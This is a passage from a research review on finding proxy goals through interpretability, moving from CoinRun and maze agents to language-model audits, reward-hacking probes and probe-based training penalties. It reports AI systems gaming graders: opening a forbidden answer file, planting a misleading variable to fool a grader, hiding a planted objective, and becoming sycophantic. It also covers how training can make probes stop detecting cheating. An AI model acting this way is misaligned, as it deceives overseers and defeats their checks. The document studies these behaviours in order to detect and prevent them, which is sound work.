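Here eₜ is the quantity being monitored, ν is its average on ordinary data, and k is an allowance that keeps small fluctuations from adding up. If eₜ is the amount by which an outcome falls short of the critic's estimate, it was only 0.0099 per step in the earlier example of an agent waiting at the wall with an estimate of 9.9. With ν = 0 and k = 0.005, the sum grows by 0.0049 per step and reaches 0.98 after 200 steps. The agent has missed the coin by then, but a level can last 1,000 steps, so an expert might still have time to go back for it.

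### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection uses a model's internals to flag outputs that the model may have produced in an unusual way. It doesn't require anyone to understand the mechanism or know in advance what might trigger the unusual behaviour. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models with a known quirk. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob.

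The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The researchers then tested them on hard questions with 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names. Besides activations, they used attributions, which here estimate how much each part of the network affects the choice between "yes" and "no". They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows averages over the tasks. The local outlier factor measures how isolated a case is compared with its nearest neighbours.

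| Input and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attributions, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

These averages hide large differences between tasks. On arithmetic, the average over detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for every operation and both models. On judging a text's sentiment, it was 0.488 for Mistral and 0.528 for Llama, about the same as guessing. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the method may be useful where the stakes are low but needs improvement where they are high.

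It is also unclear how much the detectors responded to the faulty reasoning itself. They separated Alice from Bob about as well on questions where both would give the same answer as on questions where they would differ. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version of the test that used only one name of each kind, and the researchers suspected that the detectors were picking up the names. A detector can do well on this test by picking out unfamiliar names, without detecting any error in the answer.

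The quirky models had an important advantage over the CoinRun agent because their training rewarded different answers for Alice and Bob, so they had to represent the difference. Ordinary CoinRun levels never reward an agent for treating a lone coin differently from no coin. If the agent uses the same computation to run past the coin as it does on every ordinary level, a detector that looks only for departures from normal operation has nothing to flag, even though the designers would have wanted the computation to change.

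Some scores would miss the coin even in an agent that represents it separately. One detector that Johnston and colleagues tested counts the sparse autoencoder latents that are active on a new example but never were on the trusted ones. A coin latent would have been active at the end of every ordinary level, so a lone coin would add nothing to the count.

Attributions may be more promising. Across tasks and layers, the performance of activation-based detectors was almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.97 or more in two comparisons), while the correlation between an activation-based detector and an attribution-based one was only 0.60. Attributions did modestly better in some cases where activations did no better than chance, although naively combining the two brought no overall gain. For CoinRun, a monitor could look for frames where the coin feature is active but contributes nothing to the actor's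 scores, which would directly flag an agent that detects the coin and ignores it. But the designers would first have to identify the coin feature and check that the coin does contribute on ordinary levels, because an agent that always ignores it would trigger the monitor at the end of every level.

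## Whether a proxy can be found without knowing it in advance

Nearly everyone who has looked inside an agent with a proxy goal knew the proxy before they started. Langosco and colleagues had watched their CoinRun agent run past coins before they compared value estimates at the end wall. The maze researchers knew that their network sometimes went to the corner. Their work shows that people can find traces of a goal they already know about. An analyst has a harder job when checking a new agent that no one has yet tested in a setting where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior.

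### What hindsight makes easier

An analyst who knows what the agent pursues can choose layers, inputs and features that show it. The maze researchers did this. Turner reports that they subtracted the cheese vector at every available layer and chose the one that looked interesting. Mini and colleagues found their cheese-tracking channels by looking for maps that followed the cheese.

This is a sensible way to study a behaviour one has already seen, but it only works if one knows which object to move. Searching through many candidates also produces lucky matches. Suppose that each of 128 channels has a 1% chance of seeming to follow some irrelevant object. If the channels are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. Mini and colleagues guarded against this by testing their channels on other mazes, but they already knew to look for cheese.

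Hindsight also changes how old evidence looks. For example, OpenAI's coin feature responded to the white speed square, but that looks like a clue only to someone who already knows that the agent runs to the right.

### The published CoinRun agent

The history of OpenAI's agent comes close to a blind test, though an unplanned one. Hilton and colleagues published their study in 2020, before anyone had demonstrated that CoinRun agents ignore misplaced coins. They had full access to the network and recordings of ordinary play. They reported that coins usually had positive value attribution, as one would expect, and released the weights.

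In 2021, Koch and colleagues ran the same weights on levels with the coin in random places. The agent ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it, and carried on to the end of the level. Because the weights were the same, differences in training cannot explain the contrast.

The two findings are compatible, since a coin can raise the critic's estimate without affecting the actor. But anyone using the 2020 study to predict how the agent would respond to a misplaced coin would probably have been wrong.

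The rerun was a quick check that Koch and colleagues described in a footnote without giving counts, so we don't know how often the agent got the coin. Hilton's objection about mixed versions of the game applies here too, because the shifted levels came from Procgen rather than the original CoinRun. One could control for this by moving the coin in the original game. Ordinary Procgen levels would not work as a control, because an agent that runs right will finish them whatever it is pursuing. Another option is to repeat both the analysis and the rerun on an agent trained on the Procgen version, since Hilton and colleagues released weights for that too.

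Hilton and colleagues weren't looking for a proxy and never predicted what the agent would do on shifted levels, so it would be unfair to say they failed a test. They did warn that a network could divide the credit between coins and long walls in different ways, because the two always appear together, and that example patches may not separate what causes a behaviour from what merely accompanies the cause. They left open whether features that people cannot interpret are a sign that a model will fail to generalize.

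They had even named the right pair of objects, but the agent completed 199 of 200 levels, so they had no reason to investigate further. Without a routine check for proxies, even careful researchers may notice that two cues coincide and not look into it.

### The maze team's predictions

Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, says that members of the maze team individually wrote down their predictions throughout the project, partly to guard against hindsight bias. Shard theory is the hypothesis that training gives an agent several goals, each of which becomes stronger in situations like those where pursuing it earned reward.

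The team knew from the start that the corner was a likely proxy, so the predictions tested whether the theory was right about the details, not whether anyone would discover the proxy. The table shows the predictions whose outcomes the team has reported. Percentages are Turner's stated probabilities.

| Expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Cheese attracts the agent more if it looks close, even allowing for the length of the walk | Present at first, but weak on closer examination |
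| The agent is more likely to choose cheese if the decision square is near the corner | The opposite at first; later judged a statistical artefact |
| The agent has one goal for cheese and one for the corner | Too simple, because it sometimes goes to neither |
| The first attempt at a corner vector will work (30%) | Adding the vector worked, but subtracting it did almost nothing |
| The cheese vector will work in at least 7 of the other 14 networks (80%) | It worked in 12, ambiguously in one and only trivially in one |

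Turner proposed only one behavioural experiment before the project began, which was to test whether the agent's behaviour depends on how close the cheese looks. Shard theory predicts that it does, and Mini and colleagues initially presented the effect as a success for the theory. However, when team members repeated the regression on another 10,000 runs, leaving out visual distance did not reduce accuracy.

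The expectation about the decision square seemed to fail, but the evidence against it was also weak. Used alone, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner predicted the agent's choice with 71.2% accuracy, slightly below the 71.4% achieved by always guessing "cheese". The most reasonable conclusion is that this distance has no detectable effect in either direction.

Knowing about the proxy helped Mini and colleagues find the cheese channels, but it also had a worrying effect. They expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, so when the agent went somewhere else, they dismissed it as an exception. They realized their mistake only late in the project.

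Turner's prediction about the other networks is methodologically the best of the five. He avoided looking at results from those networks before committing to a probability and a threshold. One of the networks ignores cheese, so the vector had nothing to remove, and he counted that as a trivial success. However, he judged success by eye, and he was predicting whether a known edit would work rather than what an unfamiliar network pursues.

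The published record is also incomplete. Turner promised a later post with the team's own answers, but it isn't among the four posts in the series he compiled. Without the full list, we can't tell whether the predictions the team chose to mention did better or worse than the rest. Some predictions were never recorded. For example, Turner had a hunch that he could steer the agent with a false cheese, but in his excitement he didn't write it down before first trying it.

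### What readers guessed without the network

TurnTrout also invited readers to answer a list of questions before seeing the results. The readers were told where the cheese had been in training, how the mazes varied and how the network was built, but they could not examine the network itself. Their answers give a rough idea of how much one can predict from the training set-up alone.

They got quite far. Several readers expected the agent to head for the top right and to divert to the cheese if it was near enough. One reader put a probability of 90% on the agent being more likely to take cheese that lay closer to the corner, and this turned out to be the strongest factor. The same reader gave only 35% to the idea that a decision square near the corner would make cheese more likely, so on that point the reader did better than the team. (The reader was also 92% sure that the walking distance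 from the cheese to the corner would matter in the same way, and that effect did not survive once the regression included the other distances.)

However, the readers who made these guesses had hints. The post described the network as a case of goal misgeneralization and defined a decision square as a place where the agent must choose between the cheese and the top right, which reveals the proxy. One reader had also talked to the team. The team had already finished its first round of experiments, so the questions contained further hints. For example, one question was about probes at the layer where the team had worked, and another was about an activation that would change where the agent went.

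Readers agreed much less about the network's internals. They gave probabilities from 0.5% to 80% that the network has a single objective and plans how to achieve it. Mini and colleagues later concluded that it pursues several goals depending on the context. One reader gave a probability of 85%, and another 20%, that the actor's most probable action would lead to the highest value estimate in at least 75% of decision squares on shifted mazes.

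A few questions would be hard to grade even now. For example, readers had to say whether the team could "easily" steer the agent to "a range of" places in at least 75% of mazes by changing a small share of the activations. They gave probabilities from 7% to 75% that this was impossible. The false cheese is certainly a small edit, since it changes only one of the 32,768 activations in its layer, or 0.003%. But it works less well far from the top right, so whether it succeeded depends on what counts as "a range".

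Someone who claims to have found a proxy from an agent's internals needs to do better than a person who has only read a paragraph about the agent's training. That person would probably have guessed that the maze agent's proxy was the top right corner.

### Tests with an unknown answer

Some researchers have tested interpretability methods more strictly on other kinds of network. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading cues in image datasets and trained models that demonstrably relied on the cues. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal a cue to someone who did not know what it was. One kind highlights influential parts of the image, one measures how sensitive the model is to a concept the person names, and one ranks the training images by their influence on a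 prediction.

None of the three methods was effective when the cue was unknown. They did especially badly with cues that are not visible objects, such as a blurred background. A map of influential pixels can highlight the background without showing what matters about it, and a person who has never thought of blur won't name it as a concept to test. "Move right" may be similar, since there is no object on the screen for a map to highlight.

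Adebayo and colleagues also found that maps of influential pixels sometimes indicated that a model relied on a misleading cue when it did not. So it isn't enough to show that a method finds a proxy in agents that have one, because it might also indicate one in agents that pursue the coin.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained hundreds of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on an artificial classification task. On unfamiliar data, the models followed several distinct rules. The researchers examined each model's attention patterns, which show how much it draws on each part of its input. If the patterns on ordinary data were hierarchical, meaning that they reflected how the symbols nested inside one another, the model was likely to follow a hierarchical rule on unfamiliar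 data.

This is close to what one would want for CoinRun, since examining the network's internals on ordinary data helped to predict its behaviour after a distribution shift. Surprisingly, the patterns found there were predictive even when removing them suggested that the rule did not depend on them. A feature can evidently predict what a model will do without causing it, perhaps because the same accidents of training produce both. Repairing the model would still require finding the cause.

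But Li and colleagues knew which rules were possible, and they could observe many models on unfamiliar data to learn which patterns went with which rule. An analyst could do the same for game-playing agents by training many similar ones and testing them on shifted levels. The agents would need to have different goals, though, and ordinary CoinRun training seems to produce agents that all run right. The analyst would also need to think of the relevant shift in advance.

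As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a blind test on a game-playing agent in which analysts had to name its goal from its internals. (Several groups have run blind audits of language models.)

### A fair test

Existing methods make such a test feasible. The organizers would need some agents that seek the intended goal and others that seek a proxy, and both groups would have to score equally well on ordinary levels. Otherwise an analyst could succeed by spotting which agents are better trained.

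The colour-and-shape mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek would be a good place to start, because agents trained in them can develop different preferences from a change in random seed alone. Organizers could give every agent the same training, measure each one's preferences in secret and keep those that choose one object at least 80% of the time. Knowing how the agents were trained would not help anyone tell them apart.

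CoinRun needs more preparation. One option is to train all the agents on levels with the coin in random places, rewarding some for reaching the coin and the others for reaching the end wall. The organizers would then train both groups on ordinary levels until their scores matched, and check that each group had kept its goal. However, these agents would have seen the coin away from the end wall, so they would probably have separate features for the two, and analysts who succeeded on them might still fail on an ordinary CoinRun agent.

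The test itself could run as follows.

1. The organizers toss a coin to decide which type each agent in the test will be.
2. Analysts receive the weights and recordings of ordinary play. They get no shifted levels and no description of the candidate goals.
3. For each agent, they write down what it pursues and what evidence would change their minds, and deposit the answer with the organizers.
4. Only then do they learn the two candidate goals and choose between them.
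5. A comparison group does the same with the recordings and a description of the ordinary levels, but without the weights.
6. The organizers run the agents on shifted levels and publish all the answers.

The written descriptions matter most, because offering analysts a choice between "coin" and "end wall" reveals the proxy to them. To score a description, the organizers could give it to someone who has not seen the agents and ask them to predict where each agent will go on the shifted levels. This would also expose vague answers, because "it sometimes goes for the coin" gives that person little to base a prediction on. It also helps to state in advance what would count against an answer, because, as one of TurnTrout's readers pointed out, a person who records only a prediction can easily explain away a failure and keep the assumption behind it.

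The choice between two goals is easier to score. If an analyst guesses, each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers for ten agents is equally likely. Ten patterns have exactly nine right answers and one has ten, so

P(9 or more right) = (10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 1.1%

Eight right answers would not be convincing, because a guesser gets eight or more 5.5% of the time.

This calculation is why the organizers should toss a coin for each agent. If the analysts knew there were exactly five of each type, they would label five agents as coin-seekers, so a mistake about one agent would force a mistake about another. A guesser would get at least eight right in 26 of the 252 possible selections, or 10.3%.

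Ten agents are also too few to detect a method that is good but not excellent. The table shows how often an analyst who guesses and one who is right 80% of the time would pass tests of different sizes.

| Agents | Right answers needed | Guesser passes | 80% analyst passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 38% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 30 | 22 | 0.8% | 87% |

With ten agents, the good analyst would fail more than half the time. Training thirty CoinRun agents would take about 900 GPU-hours at the rate of Langosco and colleagues, which a research group could afford. The organizers would also have to publish every attempt. If 20 teams guessed on separate tests of ten agents, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one got nine or more right, and that team would be the most likely to write a paper.

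An analyst who passes has beaten chance but not necessarily the comparison group. One way to compare the two is to look only at the agents they disagree about. Suppose the analyst is right about seven of these agents and the comparison group about one. If neither were better, the analyst would be right about seven or more of the eight only 3.5% of the time. If the comparison group did just as well, that would show the agents' goals were easy to guess, and the analyst's success could not be credited to the weights.

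### Whether varied inputs are cheaper

A sceptic could object that there is no need to trace goals inside an agent, because researchers can put it in new situations and watch what it does. Moving the coin takes a small change to the game's code, and it revealed more about OpenAI's agent than months of careful analysis might have.

The usual reply, that one must first know what to vary, is weak for CoinRun. The designers know they rewarded the coin, so moving it is an obvious test even if they don't suspect the wall or the habit of running right. The same goes for the cheese. Koch and colleagues thought of moving the coin because they had set out to produce examples of agents pursuing the wrong goal, but any designer could make it a routine check.

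An unknown proxy is harder to find by testing when the intended goal has many properties. An agent rewarded for reaching a yellow line might pursue its shape, its colour or a single colour channel, and moving the line would not distinguish these. If 20 properties stay the same throughout training, changing them one at a time takes 20 tests, but changing every pair takes 190 and every set of three takes 1,140. Some changes will also make the agent lose its skills, as changing the contrast did in CoinRun, and then the test can't show which goal it learned. Outside games, designers may be unable to create the relevant situation safely, or at all.

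Internal evidence could help an analyst decide which tests to run first. Suppose that exactly one of the 20 single changes exposes the proxy. An analyst who tries them in random order will need 10.5 tests on average. If the network's features suggested that the proxy was the wall, the analyst could start by separating the coin from the wall and might finish after one or two tests. The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive for this purpose, since a false lead adds only one test.

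In the fair test, the organizers could also let both groups request altered levels and count how many each group needs before it names the right goal. Reading the weights would be worthwhile only if it clearly reduced that number, and by enough to justify the time it took. Otherwise, a designer with a limited budget would do better to spend it on more varied levels.

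## Tracing proxy goals in language models

A CoinRun network learns only from the game, so it may never develop separate features for the coin and the end wall. A language model learns to predict a vast amount of text before anyone rewards it for completing tasks, and some of that text is about cheating, graders and flattery. An analyst can therefore search its activations for concepts that people already have words for.

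*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports the answers of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to multiple-choice questions about ways to fool automatic tests, such as manipulating the code a program returns when it exits. The model identified these tricks as cheating even before the study's reinforcement learning. Cheating is therefore a reasonable concept to look for in the model's activations, although a model can recognize a trick without being inclined to use it.

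### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

Most of this research concerns reward hacking, another name for specification gaming. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them. Unlike goal misgeneralization, this happens during training, so researchers can collect examples and build a detector from them. Ordinary CoinRun levels, however, contain no examples of an agent passing up the coin. A reward-hacking detector may therefore work very well without showing that anyone could have found the CoinRun agent's proxy goal before the coin moved.

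### Describing activations in words

An analyst has to name a concept before looking for it with a probe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, that is meant to avoid this. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method compresses an activation vector and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short text. It uses two further copies of the model under study.

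1. Run the model on some text and record the activation vector h of one layer at one token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. Give h to the first copy, the verbalizer, in place of a word in its prompt. The verbalizer writes a description z.
3. Give z, and nothing else, to the second copy, the reconstructor, which produces an estimate ĥ of the original vector.
4. Train both copies to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

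The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer chooses discrete words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction. Researchers measure the result by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation vector. The score is 0 if the reconstructor always produces h̄, and 1 if it is always exactly right. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

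This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" about at the end of a text, and first trained both copies on the resulting summaries. They also penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from this starting point. Paraphrasing the verbalizer's descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence that it was not using a hidden code.

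The descriptions still contain many false claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* started one autoencoder from deliberately false summaries. After training, its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary one, but an automated judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as true, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a description is accurate. The two autoencoders may have reconstructed about equally well because both kinds of summary quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may provide much of the information that the reconstructor needs.

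These autoencoders were trained on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with little data. In Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, but only 24% of claims about its details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and check their conclusions with other methods.

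In one such check, the researchers told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. This is causal evidence that the description captured something the model used, though the setup is fragile and did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

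### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether the method helps uncover a hidden objective. They used a model from an earlier "auditing game", in which researchers give a model a secret objective and auditors try to identify it. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training.

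The model's creators planted this objective in two stages. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, listing 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor must establish that the model has learned of these flaws in reward models as a documented phenomenon, rather than just notice a symptom such as chocolate in every recipe.

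In previous rounds of the game, successful auditors had relied on the training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on the model's own data, including the invented documents, helped automated auditors, but those trained on other text did not. The auditor in the new experiment was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was unfamiliar with the game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without any training data, this auditor won 12–15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

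That is an improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of runs, and it had more help than the comparison shows. The researchers told it that the model was misaligned. They also placed the autoencoder in a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model flaws. The output of autoencoders placed two-thirds of the way through, where the study ran its other quantitative tests, mentioned particular quirks but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

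The verbalizer also began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about the fictional study from the invented documents, though its later training included none of them. Its mentions of reward models might therefore have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. One could test this by giving it activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If it still mentioned reward models, its descriptions would be weak evidence about the model under study. Measuring how often the auditor wrongly reports a hidden objective would also require audits of models that have none.

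Access to the training data was more useful if the auditor looked in the right place. Auditors limited to the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. Auditors with all the data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause. The new method improved the win rate of auditors with all the data but did not help those with only the pretraining text.

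In a typical successful run, the auditor first got the model to show a quirk, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then read the descriptions. This internal evidence mainly connected the quirk to its cause and did not significantly increase the number of quirks found. However, references to reward models also appeared on general prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?", so the evidence did not depend entirely on seeing a quirk first.

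### Planted and learned objectives

A planted objective may be unusually easy to put into words. The invented documents described the flaws of reward models in plain English, so the model had the vocabulary a verbalizer needs. A goal like "move right", however, might exist only as a high score for one action, with nothing in the activations to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar concern about backdoors, which are hidden triggers for unusual behaviour. A model might be unable to describe its trigger even if other methods can detect it.

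In other respects, planting an objective can make it harder to find. The Haiku model had learned to hide its motives, which a CoinRun agent has no reason to do, and its objective produced dozens of seemingly unrelated quirks. The method's results on this model therefore don't reliably predict how well it would work on a proxy that arose by accident.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe some problems that nobody planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so they suspected faulty training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

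The signal came before the foreign words, but researchers looked for it only because they had already seen the model switch languages. Similarly, in one training run, the transcript already showed Claude Mythos Preview using a macro after being told not to and adding a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The descriptions helped explain this suspicious action by suggesting that the variable was meant to mislead a grader.

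Internal evidence may still be more valuable for language models than for CoinRun agents, because a language model may recognize a test. When researchers move the coin in CoinRun, they can be fairly confident that the agent isn't behaving well only because someone is watching. Anthropic reports signs of test awareness in the descriptions for 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and for less than 1% of conversations with real users. These percentages are useful for comparison, but they don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested.

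### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three open-source models and three benchmarks for agents. The company, which develops interpretability tools, counts several behaviours as reward hacking, including copying a remembered solution and reasoning about hidden tests. This definition is broad, since a model that reasons about hidden tests has not necessarily cheated.

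The researchers looked for an internal signal using simple, artificial coding examples. They subtracted the average activations on examples without cheating from the average on examples with cheating, much as the maze researchers computed their cheese vector.

To check what this direction represented, the researchers looked for ordinary text that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described a program that hid information in an image so it could cheat at a later task. These texts have little in common with the coding examples except cheating, so they are better evidence that the direction represents cheating than a high score on more code would be.

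Goodfire also says that its probes generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases that a language model monitoring the written reasoning misses. But the title's claim that models "know" they are cheating goes further than this evidence supports. A direction for cheating could become active because the model is cheating, is considering and rejecting a trick, or has instructions that forbid one.

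*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Goodfire, reports results for a similar probe on a number puzzle. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it was given only an interval that contained the target. The answer was in a file that the model was forbidden to open. On runs not used for training, the probe distinguished forbidden from permitted actions with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.98.

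The researchers trained this probe at the point where the model called a tool, so they measured the signal as the model acted. They had examples of the bad behaviour before their reinforcement learning began, because the model already opened the forbidden file in about 15% of runs. They could also obtain a direction for cheating from artificial coding examples, without any runs of the puzzle. The concept was therefore available before reinforcement learning, but that alone would not have shown that the training was about to raise the rate to 100%.

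### Penalizing cheating during training

In the puzzle, a correct answer on attempt n earned

r = 0.8 + 0.2/n

and an unsuccessful run earned nothing. A model that read the answer first could get the full reward of 1, while one that needed four attempts got 0.85. The reward therefore favoured cheating, and ordinary reinforcement learning increased it to 100% within ten updates.

To counteract this, Fel and colleagues subtracted a penalty based on the internal signal. They took the highest activation M along the cheating direction in each run and compared it with the other runs in the same group:

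r′ = r − λ(M − M̄)/σ

Here M̄ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. All versions of the method nearly eliminated cheating, and the models solved 96–98% of puzzles without opening the file. Penalizing a random direction had no such effect, so the result depended on what the signal represented. Discarding runs in which the model had cheated worked in only one of three attempts.

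The effect carried over to chess puzzles that the models had not trained on, which had a similar forbidden file. The original model opened the file in 30% of these puzzles. Ordinary training on the number puzzle raised that rate to 99%, while models trained with the penalty opened the file in at most 0.4%.

However, the number puzzle had another shortcut. The target was always the lowest number in the interval, and Fel and colleagues counted any solution as honest if the model had not opened the file. A model could therefore earn a perfect "honest" score by always aiming for the lowest number. This strategy would fail if the target were elsewhere in the interval, much as running right fails when the coin moves. Moving the target would show whether the penalty had replaced cheating with a proxy.

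### Image models that relied on misleading clues

The same study includes two experiments that resemble CoinRun more closely. In one, a model had to distinguish land birds from water birds, but all the land birds in its training images appeared on land and all the water birds on water, so it could classify every training image correctly by the background alone. After ordinary training, its accuracy was 51.6% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

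Fel and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective L for relying on the background:

penalty = λ E[ν²], where ν = (∇s(z) · v)(z · v)

Here z is the activation vector, s is the model's score for a class and v is the direction for the background. The quantity ν is an activation multiplied by a gradient, as in the quick attribution method that the OpenAI team improved on. Several versions of this penalty raised accuracy in the worst group to 93–97.7%.

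In the earlier linear model of the coin and the wall, penalizing the wall's contribution would likewise push the critic towards relying on the coin alone. SHIFT removes such a contribution after training and concept ablation blocks it during training, whereas this method penalizes it. All three require someone to specify which contribution is unwanted.

In the bird experiment, the researchers supplied this information themselves. They computed the background direction from images of 64 birds, each shown on both land and water. They didn't use labels for the type of bird, but the images separate the bird from its background, just as a shifted level separates the coin from the wall. The experiment therefore shows how to correct a known proxy, but not how to discover one.

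In the other experiment, which comes closer to discovery, the task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on X-rays. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did, so a classifier could learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an existing X-ray model. They selected the 120 features that best separated the two groups of patients and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rate how likely each was to be a misleading clue. One prompt asked about tubes, and a more general one asked about anything that was not evidence of a collapsed lung. With the general prompt, Claude picked out drains, heart-monitor leads, text on the image and the edges of the picture.

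Penalizing reliance on these features worked as well as or better than training on balanced data in several settings. The standard classifier was 33.3% accurate on its worst group, compared with 56.0% for the classifier trained on balanced data. Both accuracies are modest, and the test set had only 25 patients per group, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points.

The warning was available before the classifier existed. The X-ray model already had features for drains, and another model needed only a list of the features that separated the training groups to identify the drain features as suspicious. But the general prompt gave it a hint by mentioning medical equipment. To turn the selected features into a direction, the researchers used 600 X-rays, with equal numbers of all four combinations of disease and drain. They also chose the settings on a balanced validation set.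 The model that rated the features did not see any drain labels, but the full procedure still required images that showed the disease without a drain and a drain without the disease.

### Sycophancy that the training data did not show

In sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, the proxy is much harder to see in the data. Fel and colleagues studied a stage of training in which a language model learns from pairs of replies to prefer one over the other. They counted how often the model changed its answer to a factual question after a user challenged it.

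The model became more sycophantic during this stage, although an automated judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the pairs. The judge also found it more often in the rejected replies than in the preferred ones. The suspected cause is that a large model had written most of the preferred replies and a small model the rejected ones. The large model was over ten times as sycophantic, so learning the general difference between the two models may have taught sycophancy even through pairs that didn't show it.

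Before this stage, the researchers had found a direction that distinguished sycophantic replies from others with an AUROC of 0.981. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, penalizing reliance on this direction prevented most of the increase in sycophancy and preserved the gains on other benchmarks. But when they used it to search the training pairs, the words that activated it looked much like those that activated a random direction. Removing 30,000 pairs that activated the sycophancy direction reduced sycophancy only slightly.

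So the concept was readable before the behaviour got worse, but neither the concept nor the data clearly indicated that it would. Someone who already suspected sycophancy could have prevented it, but anyone else would have had to notice it in the model's replies.

### Whether training against a probe teaches concealment

Many researchers object to using probes in training. If a model can lower the penalty by changing how it represents cheating, it may keep cheating while the probe stops detecting it. The developers would then lose a useful warning signal and believe they had solved the problem.

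How likely this is depends on how the score enters training. Let c be the penalty for a response and π the probability that the model gives that response. The gradient of the average penalty has two parts:

∇E[c] = E[c ∇log π] + E[∇c]

The first part makes responses with a high penalty less likely. The second changes the model's activations so that the same response gets a lower penalty, which is the effect described in the objection. Developers can leave out the second part by treating the score as a fixed number, like any other reward.

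Fel and colleagues compared probes before and after training. The table also includes an experiment on harmful answers, in which training penalized a direction for harmfulness. A refitted probe is a new probe trained on the updated model.

| Training | Original probe before | Original probe after | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle, score treated as fixed (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
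| Number puzzle, both parts of the gradient (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, gradient through the probe (AUROC) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

The original probe became nearly useless on the number puzzle when training could change the activations directly. In a longer run on harmful answers, its AUROC fell to 0.30, meaning it usually rated harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. But a refitted probe worked nearly as well as the original had at the start. In response to the objection, the researchers say that the information usually moves instead of disappearing, and that a new probe can find it again.

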